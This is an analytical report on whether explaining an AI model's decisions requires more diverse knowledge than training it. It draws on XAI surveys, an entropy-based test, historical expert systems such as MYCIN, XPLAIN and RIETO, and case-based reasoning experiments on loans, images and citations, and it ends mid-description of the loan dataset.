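# Does explaining an AI model take more diverse knowledge than training it?

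## What the hypothesis claims and what would count as evidence

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. This is difficult because most current systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Engineers give a learning program a large collection of examples, called the training data, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit. A classifier is a model built this way that puts each input into one of several classes, such as "accept" or "refuse" for a loan application. Its output can be right nearly all the time without including anything a refused applicant would recognise as a reason.

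Researchers have mostly explained models "post hoc", by running a second procedure on a trained model to account for its outputs. The best-known procedures score how much each input feature contributed to a decision, which is called feature attribution. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one example and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to those results and uses the coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treats the features as the players. A feature's score is its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features. Other procedures identify the training examples that most influenced a decision, or show similar past cases.

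### The claim and the reason for it

All of these procedures derive their explanations from the model and its data. Weber, Shrestha and Johs (2021), in *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR*, suspected that these sources are too narrow. (CBR is case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones.) They hypothesised that the data a neural network or similar system requires are "less diverse in contents than the data required to explain the decisions" to humans. Their reason is that a classifier can reach high accuracy with data that describe a phenomenon from a single perspective, while the people who receive its explanations have many perspectives. For example, a lender's model may predict default well from past borrowers' income, debt and length of employment, but an applicant who wants to know what to change, or a regulator who wants to know whether the lender broke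 the law, can't find the answer in those data.

In this report, "explained model" means the trained system whose decisions someone wants explained. "Explanation data" means everything used to produce or choose an explanation, such as reasons written by experts, domain rules, lists of concepts and example inputs.

In this hypothesis, "diverse" refers to content diversity, meaning how many kinds of information the data contain. Machine learning researchers often use the word for coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible inputs the examples reach. A training set of a million loan records can cover every combination of income and debt but have low content diversity because it holds only three kinds of fact about each borrower. One page of a lending manual has almost no coverage, but it may contain a legal rule, a definition and a causal claim that no record contains. Adding another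 million records of the same kind would therefore not bear on the hypothesis. The hypothesis also concerns the data each task requires, so a company that trains a model on far more data than necessary is not a counterexample.

Missing content can be either case facts or general knowledge. A case fact is information about the particular case that the explained model never received, such as the fact that an applicant's debt is a hospital bill an insurer is about to pay. General knowledge consists of a field's concepts, rules and causal relations that hold across cases, such as the fact that lenders treat secured and unsecured debt differently. Somebody has to ask the applicant for a case fact, whereas general knowledge can be learned once from a textbook or an expert and used in thousands of decisions.

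Weber and colleagues use the term "knowledge-based explainable AI" for explaining a model with knowledge from outside the model and its training data. In their version, experts first list explanation categories, each of which can serve many decisions. The designers then look for supplemental features, which are extra variables that help select the right category for a given decision. People need to encode only the knowledge required for the additional perspectives, not the knowledge of a whole field.

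### Surveys of what explanations contain

The case for the hypothesis draws on three catalogues of explanation content. The earliest comes from research on phones and other devices that sense their surroundings and act unprompted, for example by silencing calls while the owner is in conversation. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) organises explanations around eight types of question, including why, why not and what if. Lim's doctoral thesis, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2012), continues this work, and Weber and colleagues single out two items from it. The first, "inputs", includes outside sources that a system may have drawn on. For example, credit companies buy hundreds of thousands of profiles of unidentified applicants, which explanations do not directly consider. The second item is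 "situation". For example, when an anomaly in an industrial process triggers a decision, some users want to know what the normal process looked like beforehand.

Only the industrial example is good support for the hypothesis. The machine's normal state is a fact about the specific case, and a model given only the anomalous readings never had it. In the lending example, if the lender trained its model on the purchased profiles, they are part of the training data, and the fault lies in explanations that leave them out.

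Nunes and Jannach (2020) compiled the largest catalogue in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*. They searched four databases, retrieved 1,209 papers and kept 217. Of these, 190 described a technique or tool that generates explanations. The reviewers labelled the content of each and identified 17 types in four groups: the user's preferences and inputs, the inference process, background and complementary information, and the available alternatives with their features. Weber and colleagues read the background group as mostly external to the data or knowledge the systems used.

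The review does not support that reading. Nunes and Jannach found that the background knowledge in explanations was "almost always associated with the decision inference process", and that only four approaches, all in online shopping, drew on external sources, namely product reviews. But the reviewers excluded systems that only present background knowledge independent of the decision at hand, so their selection rule removed some of the relevant material. Many of the remaining systems were also expert systems, programs that reason with rules written by specialists. Such a program already contains the rules of its field, whereas those rules would be external to a network trained on records. The reviewers also counted what designers had built, and a designer may leave out something users badly need because it is hard to get.

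Two companion papers come closer to identifying what a system needs in order to explain. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) collects nine types of explanation from computer science, philosophy and the social sciences, with a question that a clinician might ask for each. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) specifies in machine-readable form what a system must have before it can give each type. The table summarizes both papers.

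| Type of explanation | What a clinician might ask | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-based | How did the system reach this advice? | A record of its steps |
| Counterfactual | Would the advice change if the patient had a high heart risk? | An alternative input and the resulting output |
| Contrastive | Why this drug and not my usual one? | Two possible recommendations and the facts behind each |
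| Case-based | Where else has the system advised this? | A similar earlier case with its explanation |
| Statistical | How many such patients recovered? | Numerical data on outcomes |
| Simulation-based | What will happen if we follow the advice? | A working imitation of the situation |
| Scientific | What is the biological basis? | Studies, theories or measurements |
| Everyday | Why does this make sense? | Common knowledge, or a clinician's experience |
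| Contextual | What in the wider situation prompted this? | Information beyond the explicit inputs and output |

A trained model and its inputs can provide trace and counterfactual explanations. Most of the other types of explanation need other information at least some of the time, and scientific and everyday explanations clearly need general knowledge. Chari and colleagues studied how clinicians worked with a prototype for diabetes care and found that everyday and contextual explanations made up more than half of those required. The clinicians often explained a patient's case with "clinical pearls", rules of thumb from experience. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis in any of the catalogues, but it is limited. The panel that set the prototype's requirements had three specialists, and the researchers recorded which explanations the work required but did not test whether providing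 them led to better treatment decisions.

### How, whether and what next

Much of the disagreement about missing knowledge goes away once we ask what the person seeking an explanation wants. An applicant who asks why the bank refused may want to know which inputs moved the score, and by what steps. They may instead want a justification, which would give them grounds to believe that the refusal was sound. Or they may just want to know what to do now.

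A fixed model's computation depends on its input and its internal numbers. Lending law and the applicant's plans played no part in it unless somebody included them in the input. A report of the computation therefore needs no further facts about lending or the applicant. But it may need outside concepts, because a person has to be able to understand it. If a unit in an image classifier responds to a certain arrangement of pixels, for example, calling that arrangement "stripes" requires a concept of stripes and a way to recognise them.

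Justifying a model's output is different from advising the person who uses it. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a heat map laid over a mammogram that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found. The map contains no risk factors, no diagnostic information and no help with deciding what to do next. It may be a perfect account of which parts of the image the model used, but it lacks medical knowledge that closer inspection of the map can't supply.

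An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model did, and plausible if people find it convincing. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, that an explanation can have one quality without the other, and that looking at it is a poor way to judge whether it is faithful. If a heat map looks odd, the viewer cannot know whether the model went wrong or the method that drew the map did. A sensible-looking map is no safer, since a flawed method can draw one for a flawed model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite experiments in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

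Outside knowledge makes this problem worse. A system that attaches a textbook reason to each prediction will nearly always sound better than one that lists coefficients, even though the reason may have had nothing to do with the prediction. In that case the reason is false as a report of the computation, but it need not do harm if the user takes it as a justification, which a specialist could check against the facts of the case. A finding that people prefer explanations with more knowledge in them is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, because they might prefer them only for how they sound.

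### A test in terms of information

The hypothesis can take a form that is exact enough to fail. Let X be the input to the explained model, Y its output and E the right explanation category for that case. Weber and colleagues pose the task of choosing E from X and Y, and they report that the task is "typically indeterminate" because explanations include contents that are in neither the data nor the model. They leave it there, with accuracy as their measure. Information theory supplies a sharper statement:

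H(E | X, Y) > 0

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expression H(E | X, Y) is the uncertainty about the right explanation that remains, on average, for somebody who already knows the input and the output. Written out,

H(E | X, Y) = − Σ p(x, y) Σ p(e | x, y) log₂ p(e | x, y),

where the outer sum runs over input-output pairs and the inner one over explanations. It equals zero exactly when the input and output always settle which explanation is right. The strong form of the hypothesis is that they do not.

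Suppose four applicants submit identical records and the model refuses all four. Two of them need explanation A, that their debt is too high and they should pay some of it off before applying again. The other two owe a hospital bill that an insurer will settle next month, so they need explanation B, that they should wait for the payment and then apply. Any rule that uses only the record and the decision must give all four the same explanation, so it is right for two at most. Accuracy cannot exceed 50%, random guessing does no better on average, and the uncertainty about which explanation an applicant needs is exactly 1 bit. If three applicants needed A and one needed B, the ceiling would be 75% and the uncertainty about 0.81 bits. A better algorithm cannot raise either ceiling, but recording whether an insurer will pay would reduce the uncertainty to zero and let a simple rule get all four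 right.

The same reasoning shows what does not count. Let F be a feature computed from X and Y, such as the ratio of debt to income. The four applicants have identical records, so they have identical ratios, and the ceiling stays where it was. In general

H(E | X, Y, F) = H(E | X, Y) whenever F is a function of X and Y,

because anyone who knows X and Y can work out F.

Yet adding such a feature can raise measured accuracy a good deal. Suppose the right explanation depends on whether debt exceeds half of income, and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar stored case, has fifty cases to learn from. Two applicants can have similar incomes and similar debts but fall on opposite sides of the line, so the method makes mistakes. Adding the ratio of debt to income removes many of them. The ratio contains no new fact about any applicant, but it supplies a calculation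 that this weak learner doesn't do itself. The experiments on loans, images and citations use gains in accuracy as evidence, but a gain supports the strong claim only if the added feature carried information that the input and output did not.

Uncertainty can be above zero even when no fact is missing. Two loan officers with different habits may explain the same record differently, and their disagreement raises H(E | X, Y) just as a missing fact would. Photographs can hide a missing fact instead. Hardly any two are identical pixel for pixel, so in a finite collection each input occurs once, with one explanation, and the estimated uncertainty is zero whatever the true value. In both situations, the convincing demonstration is to name the missing fact and show that it separates cases the method had not seen before.

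Sometimes explanations of the same decision differ only because different people are asking. The applicant, the regulator and the engineer who maintains the model look at the same record and the same refusal, but each needs a different explanation. H(E | X, Y) is then above zero and the strong claim is true, but only by a small margin, because adding one field that records which of the three is asking removes the uncertainty, which is at most about 1.6 bits. The reason Weber and colleagues give, that audiences have many perspectives, supports no more than this by itself. Supporting a larger difference requires showing that the regulator's explanation contains information, such as the text of a statute, that the training data lacked.

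The entropy test does not help with that claim, which is about general knowledge. Suppose a patient's record lists a certain drug and a high potassium level, and the right explanation is that the drug raises potassium. The record determines the explanation, so H(E | X, Y) is zero. But even a million such records labelled "high risk" and "low risk" would not include how the drug acts on the kidney. Somebody has to add that from pharmacology, either as a rule or as a set of cases with the reasons written next to them. A weaker form of the hypothesis covers this situation by saying that the input and output may determine the explanation, but that getting from one to the other requires content the training data do not hold. The feature that merely restates the record may also deserve some credit under this weaker form, since someone had to know about lending to see that the ratio of debt to income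 was worth computing.

Evidence for the weaker form has to come from comparing explanations of the same decisions with and without the outside knowledge, while keeping everything else fixed. The comparison must measure something other than how convincing the explanations sound. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend testing whether people do a specific task better, such as finding a fault in the model or making a sound decision. A working system that uses a lot of domain knowledge does not by itself provide this evidence, though it may show that its designers thought the knowledge was necessary.

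### Explaining models or serving users

Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs to explainable AI. *XAI is in trouble* (Weber, Johs and colleagues, 2024) lists disagreement about the field's scope as the first of four problems, followed by loose definitions, doubtful motivations and inconsistent evaluation.

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025), which draws on the philosophy of science, distinguishes a narrow view of explanation from a broad one. On the narrow view, which Boge and Mosig illustrate by citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an explanation describes how a model works, not how the world works. On the broad view, researchers may also use a model to learn about the processes that produced its data. In their example, particle physicists removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data, and the network's performance collapsed. The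 experiment showed which information the network had been using, but not how it used it. Boge and Mosig defend the broad view, but say the output of an XAI method leads to scientific understanding only within a research process where people interpret it with background knowledge and test it.

If explaining means reporting a computation, the model and the input contain everything an explanation needs except the vocabulary, so the hypothesis is only a claim about vocabulary. Under the broad view, explanations almost inevitably need more content than training did, because a network can predict well from correlations without any statement of the mechanism behind them. Boge and Mosig use the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which predicts the shapes of proteins but gives no mechanism for how they fold.

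Two position papers from 2026 focus the question on users but give opposite advice. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations have value only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them, and that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. They used a language model to survey 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% named explaining results to end users as a challenge. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on the insides of models from their criticism when it aims at scientific understanding, so their argument allows for the narrow project as well as the broad one.

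Afroogh and colleagues would prefer to stop explaining complex models to end users. They argue that most users can't follow an explanation detailed enough to be faithful, and that simplifying it enough for them to follow makes it unfaithful. They propose to keep technical study of the models for specialists and to give everyone else systems that qualified experts have tested and certified. They note that doctors prescribed paracetamol safely for decades without a complete account of how it works. If they are right, many users could do without the explanation, so the missing content matters less than Weber, Shrestha and Johs supposed. The argument is strongest where a person only has to decide whether to rely on an output. It is much weaker for the refused applicant, who could have full confidence in a certified model and still not know whether to pay off the debt or wait for the insurer.

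## MYCIN, a medical program that could diagnose but not justify its rules

Even a program that anyone can read line by line can leave out information needed to explain it. MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, diagnosed infections such as meningitis and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge came from if-then rules that doctors and programmers wrote together, not from training data.

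### Explanation by reciting rules

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To find out which organism was causing an infection, it collected the rules with conclusions about organisms and checked whether each rule's conditions were met. A condition could become a new goal with rules of its own, and this continued until the program needed a fact that only the doctor could supply, which it then asked the doctor for. Many conclusions came with a "certainty factor", a number indicating how strong the evidence was.

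Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected experts to accept a program like MYCIN more readily if it could explain its actions. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe the two commands MYCIN offered for this. When a doctor typed WHY in reply to a question, MYCIN displayed its current goal and the rule that needed the answer. Doctors could also type HOW after a conclusion to see the rules that had led to it.

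Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY and learns that the answer bears on whether Smith is immunosuppressed. A second WHY shows that this bears on whether Smith has received corticosteroids. A third brings up Rule 543, which treats steroids as evidence that certain bacteria are causing the meningitis. The doctor now knows how MYCIN will use the answer, but not why steroids should point to those bacteria, and MYCIN has no further explanation to print.

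These replies were faithful because they showed the rules the program was running. But they were poor justifications, which became obvious only when Clancey tried to use them for teaching. He built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The team had expected to reuse a finished explanation facility, and was surprised by how little it could do for a student. GUIDON could not justify a rule or describe the diagnostic approach behind the order of the questions.

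### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

Tetracycline binds to growing bone and discolours the teeth, so a child who takes it may end up with blackened permanent teeth. People regard that as a harm, so doctors avoid the drug for children. MYCIN contained none of these steps. It needed only the patient's age to reach the right decision. The intermediate steps are the same for every child, so going through them each time would have added work without changing any ordinary prescription.

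The rule supports only the weaker form of the hypothesis. The child's age and the rejected drug determine which explanation is right, and MYCIN lacked general knowledge about how the drug affects bones and how people view black teeth.

MYCIN didn't need the reasons behind its rules for routine cases, but when circumstances change, those reasons help with deciding as well as explaining. If an infection is likely to kill a child and tetracycline would stop it, a doctor who knows that the rule against the drug exists to prevent stained teeth can decide to use it anyway. MYCIN had no basis for making that exception. Clancey gives another example, in which freak winds carried the organisms that cause a form of meningitis to the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the disease by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, so a rule that relied on travel history would not work for these patients.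 Somebody who understood how the disease spreads could still make sense of their cases.

How much detail an explanation needs depends on the listener. Each step in the tetracycline chain can be explained in more detail, which soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation can stop when it reaches concepts the listener already knows. Most people are satisfied to hear that the drug discolours teeth and don't ask why that is undesirable.

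### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds, which he called strategy, structure and support. His main example was the steroids rule, Rule 543. It applies when the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It concludes that the cause may be *E. coli*, with a certainty factor of 0.4, or one of two other organisms.

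Support is the knowledge that makes the rule believable. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body, such as *E. coli*. The effect of tetracycline on teeth is the same sort of knowledge.

Structure is the set of categories that relate one rule to another. Patients who take steroids and patients with a low white blood cell count are both compromised hosts, meaning their defences against infection are weak. The bacteria in Rule 543 are gram-negative rods, which are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. With these categories, a teacher can present the steroids rule and the white-cell rule as two cases of one principle, that weak defences suggest unusual organisms. MYCIN contained almost none of these categories. Its white-cell rule went directly from a laboratory number to three bacteria without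 the concept of leukopenia (a low white cell count), and the program had no record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next. For example, a doctor might ask about steroids to find out whether to consider more possible causes than usual. MYCIN had a kind of plan, but it was implicit in the order of each rule's conditions. Rule 543 lists meningitis before bacterial infection, so the program established the general diagnosis before the specific one. MYCIN could not report this as a plan because it was encoded only as a sequence of conditions.

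Some of the order in which MYCIN asked its questions had no medical reason that a student could learn. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. It therefore asked about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543).

According to Clancey, the certainty factor in a causal rule generally combined the probability of a diagnosis with a judgement about how serious it would be to overlook that diagnosis when choosing treatment. The program could use the combined number, but a person could not tell from it whether *E. coli* was likely or merely dangerous.

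Clancey's team reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, to recover the missing content. This took many hours of consultation with the rules' original authors. NEOMYCIN had an explicit classification of diseases and general instructions, such as to pursue any unusual causes. When considering gram-negative rods, it checked whether the patient was a compromised host before turning to particular factors such as the white cell count, much as a doctor would. But when Clancey reviewed several knowledge-based systems, including NEOMYCIN, he found that none represented support.

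He did write a separate demonstration program that supplied some of it. It related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general script of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, reproduces there and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one bacterium, it explained that alcoholics may breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defenses against infection are weakened. The reader still had to know that the bacterium lives in the mouth and can travel from the lungs to the brain's lining through the blood. But one script served all 40 rules, which suggests that explaining many decisions can take relatively little knowledge.

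Clancey considered rewriting the diagnostic rules in terms of the script and advised against it. Doctors usually can't observe how an organism entered the body, and often infer the route from the diagnosis afterward. A program that tried to establish each causal step first would diagnose inefficiently. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than MYCIN's lack of causal knowledge alone, because it explains why knowledge that improves an explanation could hinder decisions.

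### Keeping the reasons a program was built on

William Swartout met the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares such a program to a cook who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The designers had needed medical reasons to write the program, but left them out because the program could run without them.

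He solved this by having a computer write the advisor and record why it wrote each part. XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. The "domain model" contains causal facts, such as that low potassium in the blood increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of parts other than its normal pacemaker to set the beat. The "domain principles" are general methods, such as reducing a drug's dose when the patient has a condition that worsens the drug's dangerous effects.

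To build the part of the advisor that anticipates an overdose, XPLAIN searches the domain model for conditions that fit that principle. It finds that digitalis increases automaticity, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat, and that low potassium and high calcium do the same. It therefore writes a check for each of these two conditions, and each check reduces the dose. If one condition caused the other, reducing the dose twice for a patient with both would count the same problem twice. XPLAIN finds in the model that the conditions are independent and that their effects add up, so it has the advisor apply both reductions. It saves the facts it matched at each step.

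When the old advisor asked for the patient's calcium level and the user asked why, it replied that it was trying to "check sensitivity due to calcium". The new advisor explains that high calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity, and that it will reduce the dose if calcium is high. These causal facts came from the domain model and also determined which checks the advisor contains. The justification therefore correctly explains why the program was written as it was, even though the finished advisor doesn't reason about automaticity when it calculates a dose.

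Swartout worked with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore on a successor, the Explainable Expert System, which also kept an explicit model of a program's development. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes a system that can respond when a user does not understand its first answer. The system records the goal and plan behind each explanation, along with its assumptions, so that it can interpret a follow-up question or clarify the point the user did not understand.

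Swartout supports his claim of better explanations by comparing the old and new answers side by side. The new answers give medical reasons that the old ones lacked, but the comparison does not show that doctors make better decisions with them. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (1994), Wick, who co-authored a competing approach, called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thought the information best suited to the engineers who build such systems.

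### A separate line of explanation

In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson complained that existing explanations were little more than traces of the program's steps, which suit engineers better than users. They proposed treating explanation as a separate problem that draws on additional domain knowledge. The expert system itself can stay as it is. Wick compares this approach with how human experts explain themselves. They remember only parts of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps with textbook knowledge to produce a connected account.

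Wick and Thompson's prototype was called REX. As Lacave and Diez outline it, the expert system first passes REX a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter selects the clues that the explanation should cover. REX then searches its own store of domain knowledge for concepts that justify them, and a final component turns the result into ordinary language. The explanation can therefore take a different route from evidence to conclusion than the expert system did.

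A later system makes the consequences of this easier to follow. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied the approach to plans for shaping metal on a lathe. Their tool, RIETO, uses rules and informal notes that the team had gathered from textbooks, past cases and human experts. In a sample session, a user looks at the second cut in a plan and asks why the replaceable cutting tip is of size 15. RIETO answers such a question in four steps:

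1. It collects every rule that recommends a tip size, whichever size that is.
2. It discards the rules whose conditions do not hold for this workpiece.
3. Among the rest, it looks for rules that agree with the plan.
4. It picks the one most specific to the case.

The user gets a rule that cuts of a certain thickness should use a square tip of size 15. When the user asks why the rule is valid, RIETO looks up the reason someone linked to it when building the knowledge base. If the user also asks for the source, RIETO gives the title of a textbook on lathes.

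RIETO never checks whether the planner used that rule. Kühn and Birk consider whether this deceives the user. They concede that developers need a trace of what the planner did, because they have to verify that it works correctly. But they argue that the machine's operator mostly wants to know whether the plan is any good, and that arguments from independent knowledge are a better guide to that. If RIETO can find no rule in favour of a choice, it reports this to the user and lists the applicable rules that support a different choice. A trace can't provide this criticism, because it consists of the planner's own steps.

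The third step weakens this defence because, as Kühn and Birk acknowledge, it creates a bias in favour of the plan. Suppose two applicable rules recommend size 15 and five recommend another size. A user who asks only why the plan has size 15 will see a rule that supports it. To learn of the five rules against it, the user has to ask why the plan does not use the other size, or request everything the system has on the subject. The explanation is true about lathes but selective, and the user may also mistake it for a report of how the planner reached its choice.

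Wick and Thompson argued that their model of explanation significantly improved on traditional ones, and Wick repeated the claim in 1994 without giving a measurement.

### How necessary was the missing knowledge?

Many questions about MYCIN's rules could be answered without additional knowledge. Clancey thought that when a rule rested on a definition, an identifying property or a plain fact, it was enough to say so. For example, the rule that male patients are not pregnant needs no causal explanation. Most of the MYCIN rules that identified an organism from laboratory observations relied on such properties. The rules that did require more knowledge were mainly causal.

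Swartout found a similar mixture in the spring of 1979, when he had medical students and fellows try the old digitalis advisor and ask questions aloud. Some wanted to know how the program calculated something, which a plain translation of its code could show. Others wanted a medical justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. (The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.) Still others did not understand what the program was asking. One could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but unchanging. Answering that requires some idea of how the user's understanding of a word differs from its meaning in the program, which XPLAIN did not attempt to work out. Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts, so it is unclear how often people wanted a justification.

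Other researchers asked how far explanation could go using only existing knowledge. Wick and his colleague J. R. Slagle had taken up this question in 1989. Participants in a 1993 workshop that Wick summarises concluded that, when an explanation is based on a program's trace, the program's problem-solving method mainly helps to answer comparative questions, such as what would happen if a fact were different or why the system had not reached another conclusion. A refused loan applicant would probably ask both.

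The experts often did not have the missing knowledge either. Clancey found that doctors who believed and followed a rule very often could not say why it was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had gone through. Some may never have learned the underlying cause. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research had discredited this explanation, but it still helped them remember the rule. Correct justifications for a system's rules may therefore have to come from research rather than from the people whose decisions the system imitates.

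Clancey had originally thought of a rule's justification, which he called support, as an objective record of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he called it a "design rationale", an argument for choosing one version of a model over another in light of how people had used the earlier version. He wrote that any number of such arguments for or against a rule are possible as circumstances change. This is a problem for a test that assumes each decision has one right explanation, but it hardly reduces how much users need to know. Clancey now wanted students to learn who had drawn up a classification of diseases, where specialists disagreed about it and when it was misleading, none of which MYCIN needed for a diagnosis. He still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound.

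Few developers took up any of these remedies. In 2004 Lacave and Diez judged that most expert systems at the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had, and that research on explanation seldom reached real applications. Perhaps users managed without the extra knowledge, or perhaps collecting it took too much work. Given the hours that Clancey's team spent with the people who wrote the rules, the work involved was probably part of the reason.

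### Hand-written rules and trained models

MYCIN and a trained classifier both leave out the reasons behind their rules, and for much the same reason. MYCIN's developers recorded what the program needed to reach correct conclusions, and a learning algorithm keeps whatever reduces its errors. Either system can rule out tetracycline from a child's age alone, so nobody building one needs to include the drug's effect on teeth, which is why the rule exists.

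MYCIN's rules were written in medical terms, so a reader who did not know why steroids mattered could at least see that they did, whereas a neural network's internal numbers have no such labels. Clancey could also ask the people who wrote the rules why a rule included a particular condition. Nobody chose a network's individual numbers for a medical reason. In that respect, they are more like the numbering of MYCIN's rules, which affected every consultation but had no rationale to uncover.

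XPLAIN's remedy is therefore hard to apply to a neural network, because it requires building the program from explicit reasons. Reconstruction is easier to apply, since it needs only some clues about what the system did and a separate source of domain knowledge. But its main weakness, that the explanation may not match what the system did, is worse with a network. Anyone who doubted a reconstructed explanation of MYCIN could compare it with the rules that had fired. With a network, the clues have to come from a method such as feature attribution, which may also be wrong.

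## The experiments that put the hypothesis to the test: loans, images and citations

In the 2021 paper that stated the hypothesis, Weber and colleagues explained neural networks with separately stored knowledge, much as Wick and Thompson had done for expert systems. They also measured how often their system picked the right explanation with and without extra knowledge. Accuracy rose with the extra knowledge for loan decisions, photographs and recommended citations. But nearly all the features they added could be worked out from what the explained model already had, so the results are much weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they first appear.

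### Choosing an explanation from a list

In the first step of the method, experts in a field, or people who have read up on it, define a function that takes an input-output pair and an explanation category, and returns 1 if the category explains the pair and 0 if it doesn't. In the loan study, for example, one category is that an applicant with no job and a less than excellent credit score is rejected.

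A program then has to pick the right category from the input and the explained model's output. In the second step, the designers propose supplemental features and test them one at a time and then together. They compare the results with a baseline that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and keep the features that raise accuracy.

Weber and colleagues picked the categories by case-based reasoning. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025), in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, describe this as a cycle of four steps. A program retrieves past cases that resemble the new problem, reuses their solutions, revises the result if it turns out badly, and retains the new case. In the experiments, each case's problem was an input with the model's output, and its solution was an explanation category. The program needed only retrieval and reuse, since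 it just copied the category of the most similar stored decisions.

To retrieve cases, the program needs a measure of similarity. Weber and colleagues used weighted nearest neighbours, which in its usual form calculates the similarity of two cases a and b as

S(a, b) = Σ wⱼ sⱼ(a, b) / Σ wⱼ,

where sⱼ is their similarity on feature j and wⱼ is the weight of that feature. For a feature that is only a label, sⱼ is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. For a number, it is 1 minus the difference between the two values, divided by the range of the scale.

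Suppose two accepted loan applicants are one point apart on job stability, equal on credit score and two points apart on debt, and each scale spans three points. Their similarities on these features are 0.67, 1 and 0.33, and their similarity on the decision is 1. With equal weights, the overall similarity is 0.75. Doubling the weight on debt lowers this to 0.67, and another applicant may become the nearest neighbour.

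The weights came from an algorithm called ReliefF. It goes through the cases and compares each one with its nearest neighbours in the same explanation category and its nearest neighbours in other categories. Roughly,

wⱼ = (average difference on feature j from neighbours in other categories) − (average difference on feature j from neighbours in the same category).

A feature therefore gets a high weight if its value tends to differ between cases that need different explanations and match between cases that need the same one.

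Weber and colleagues measured accuracy with leave-one-out testing. They set one case aside, predicted its category from all the others, checked the answer, and repeated this for every case. This makes good use of small collections because only one case is held back at a time.

They gave two reasons for choosing the explanations with case-based reasoning instead of a neural network. First, case-based reasoning is transparent, since anybody can look at the cases it retrieved. Second, it allows a fairer comparison. If researchers train a network with a feature and then blank it out to see how far accuracy drops, the network has to handle inputs unlike any in its training, and that mismatch may cause part of the drop. Nearest neighbours avoids this problem because the stored cases and the test case always have the same features.

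Retraining the network for each set of features would also remove the mismatch, so the argument for using nearest neighbours instead is mostly about convenience. That is reasonable with a few dozen cases. But nearest neighbours can become more accurate when given a calculation that adds no new information, as in the earlier example of the debt-to-income ratio. Using this method therefore made it easier to improve accuracy, but the improvements were harder to interpret.

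The table gives the main results. The last column converts the gain in percentage points into a number of cases.

| Study | Cases | Categories | Baseline accuracy | Best accuracy | Extra cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, inputs as bare labels | 54 | 15 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 6 |
| Loans, actual inputs | 54 | 15 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 7 |
| Images | 120 | 12 | 24.2% | 36.7% | 15 |
| Citations | 100 | 2 | 63.4% | 72.6% | about 9 |

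### Fifty-four invented loan applications

The loan data came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, wanted decisions whose correct explanation was known in advance, so that they could score explanation methods against it. They described each applicant by three features with four possible values:

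- x₁ is job stability, from 2 (no job) to 5 (employed for more than three years).
- x₂ is credit score, from 0 (below 580) to 3 (above 750).
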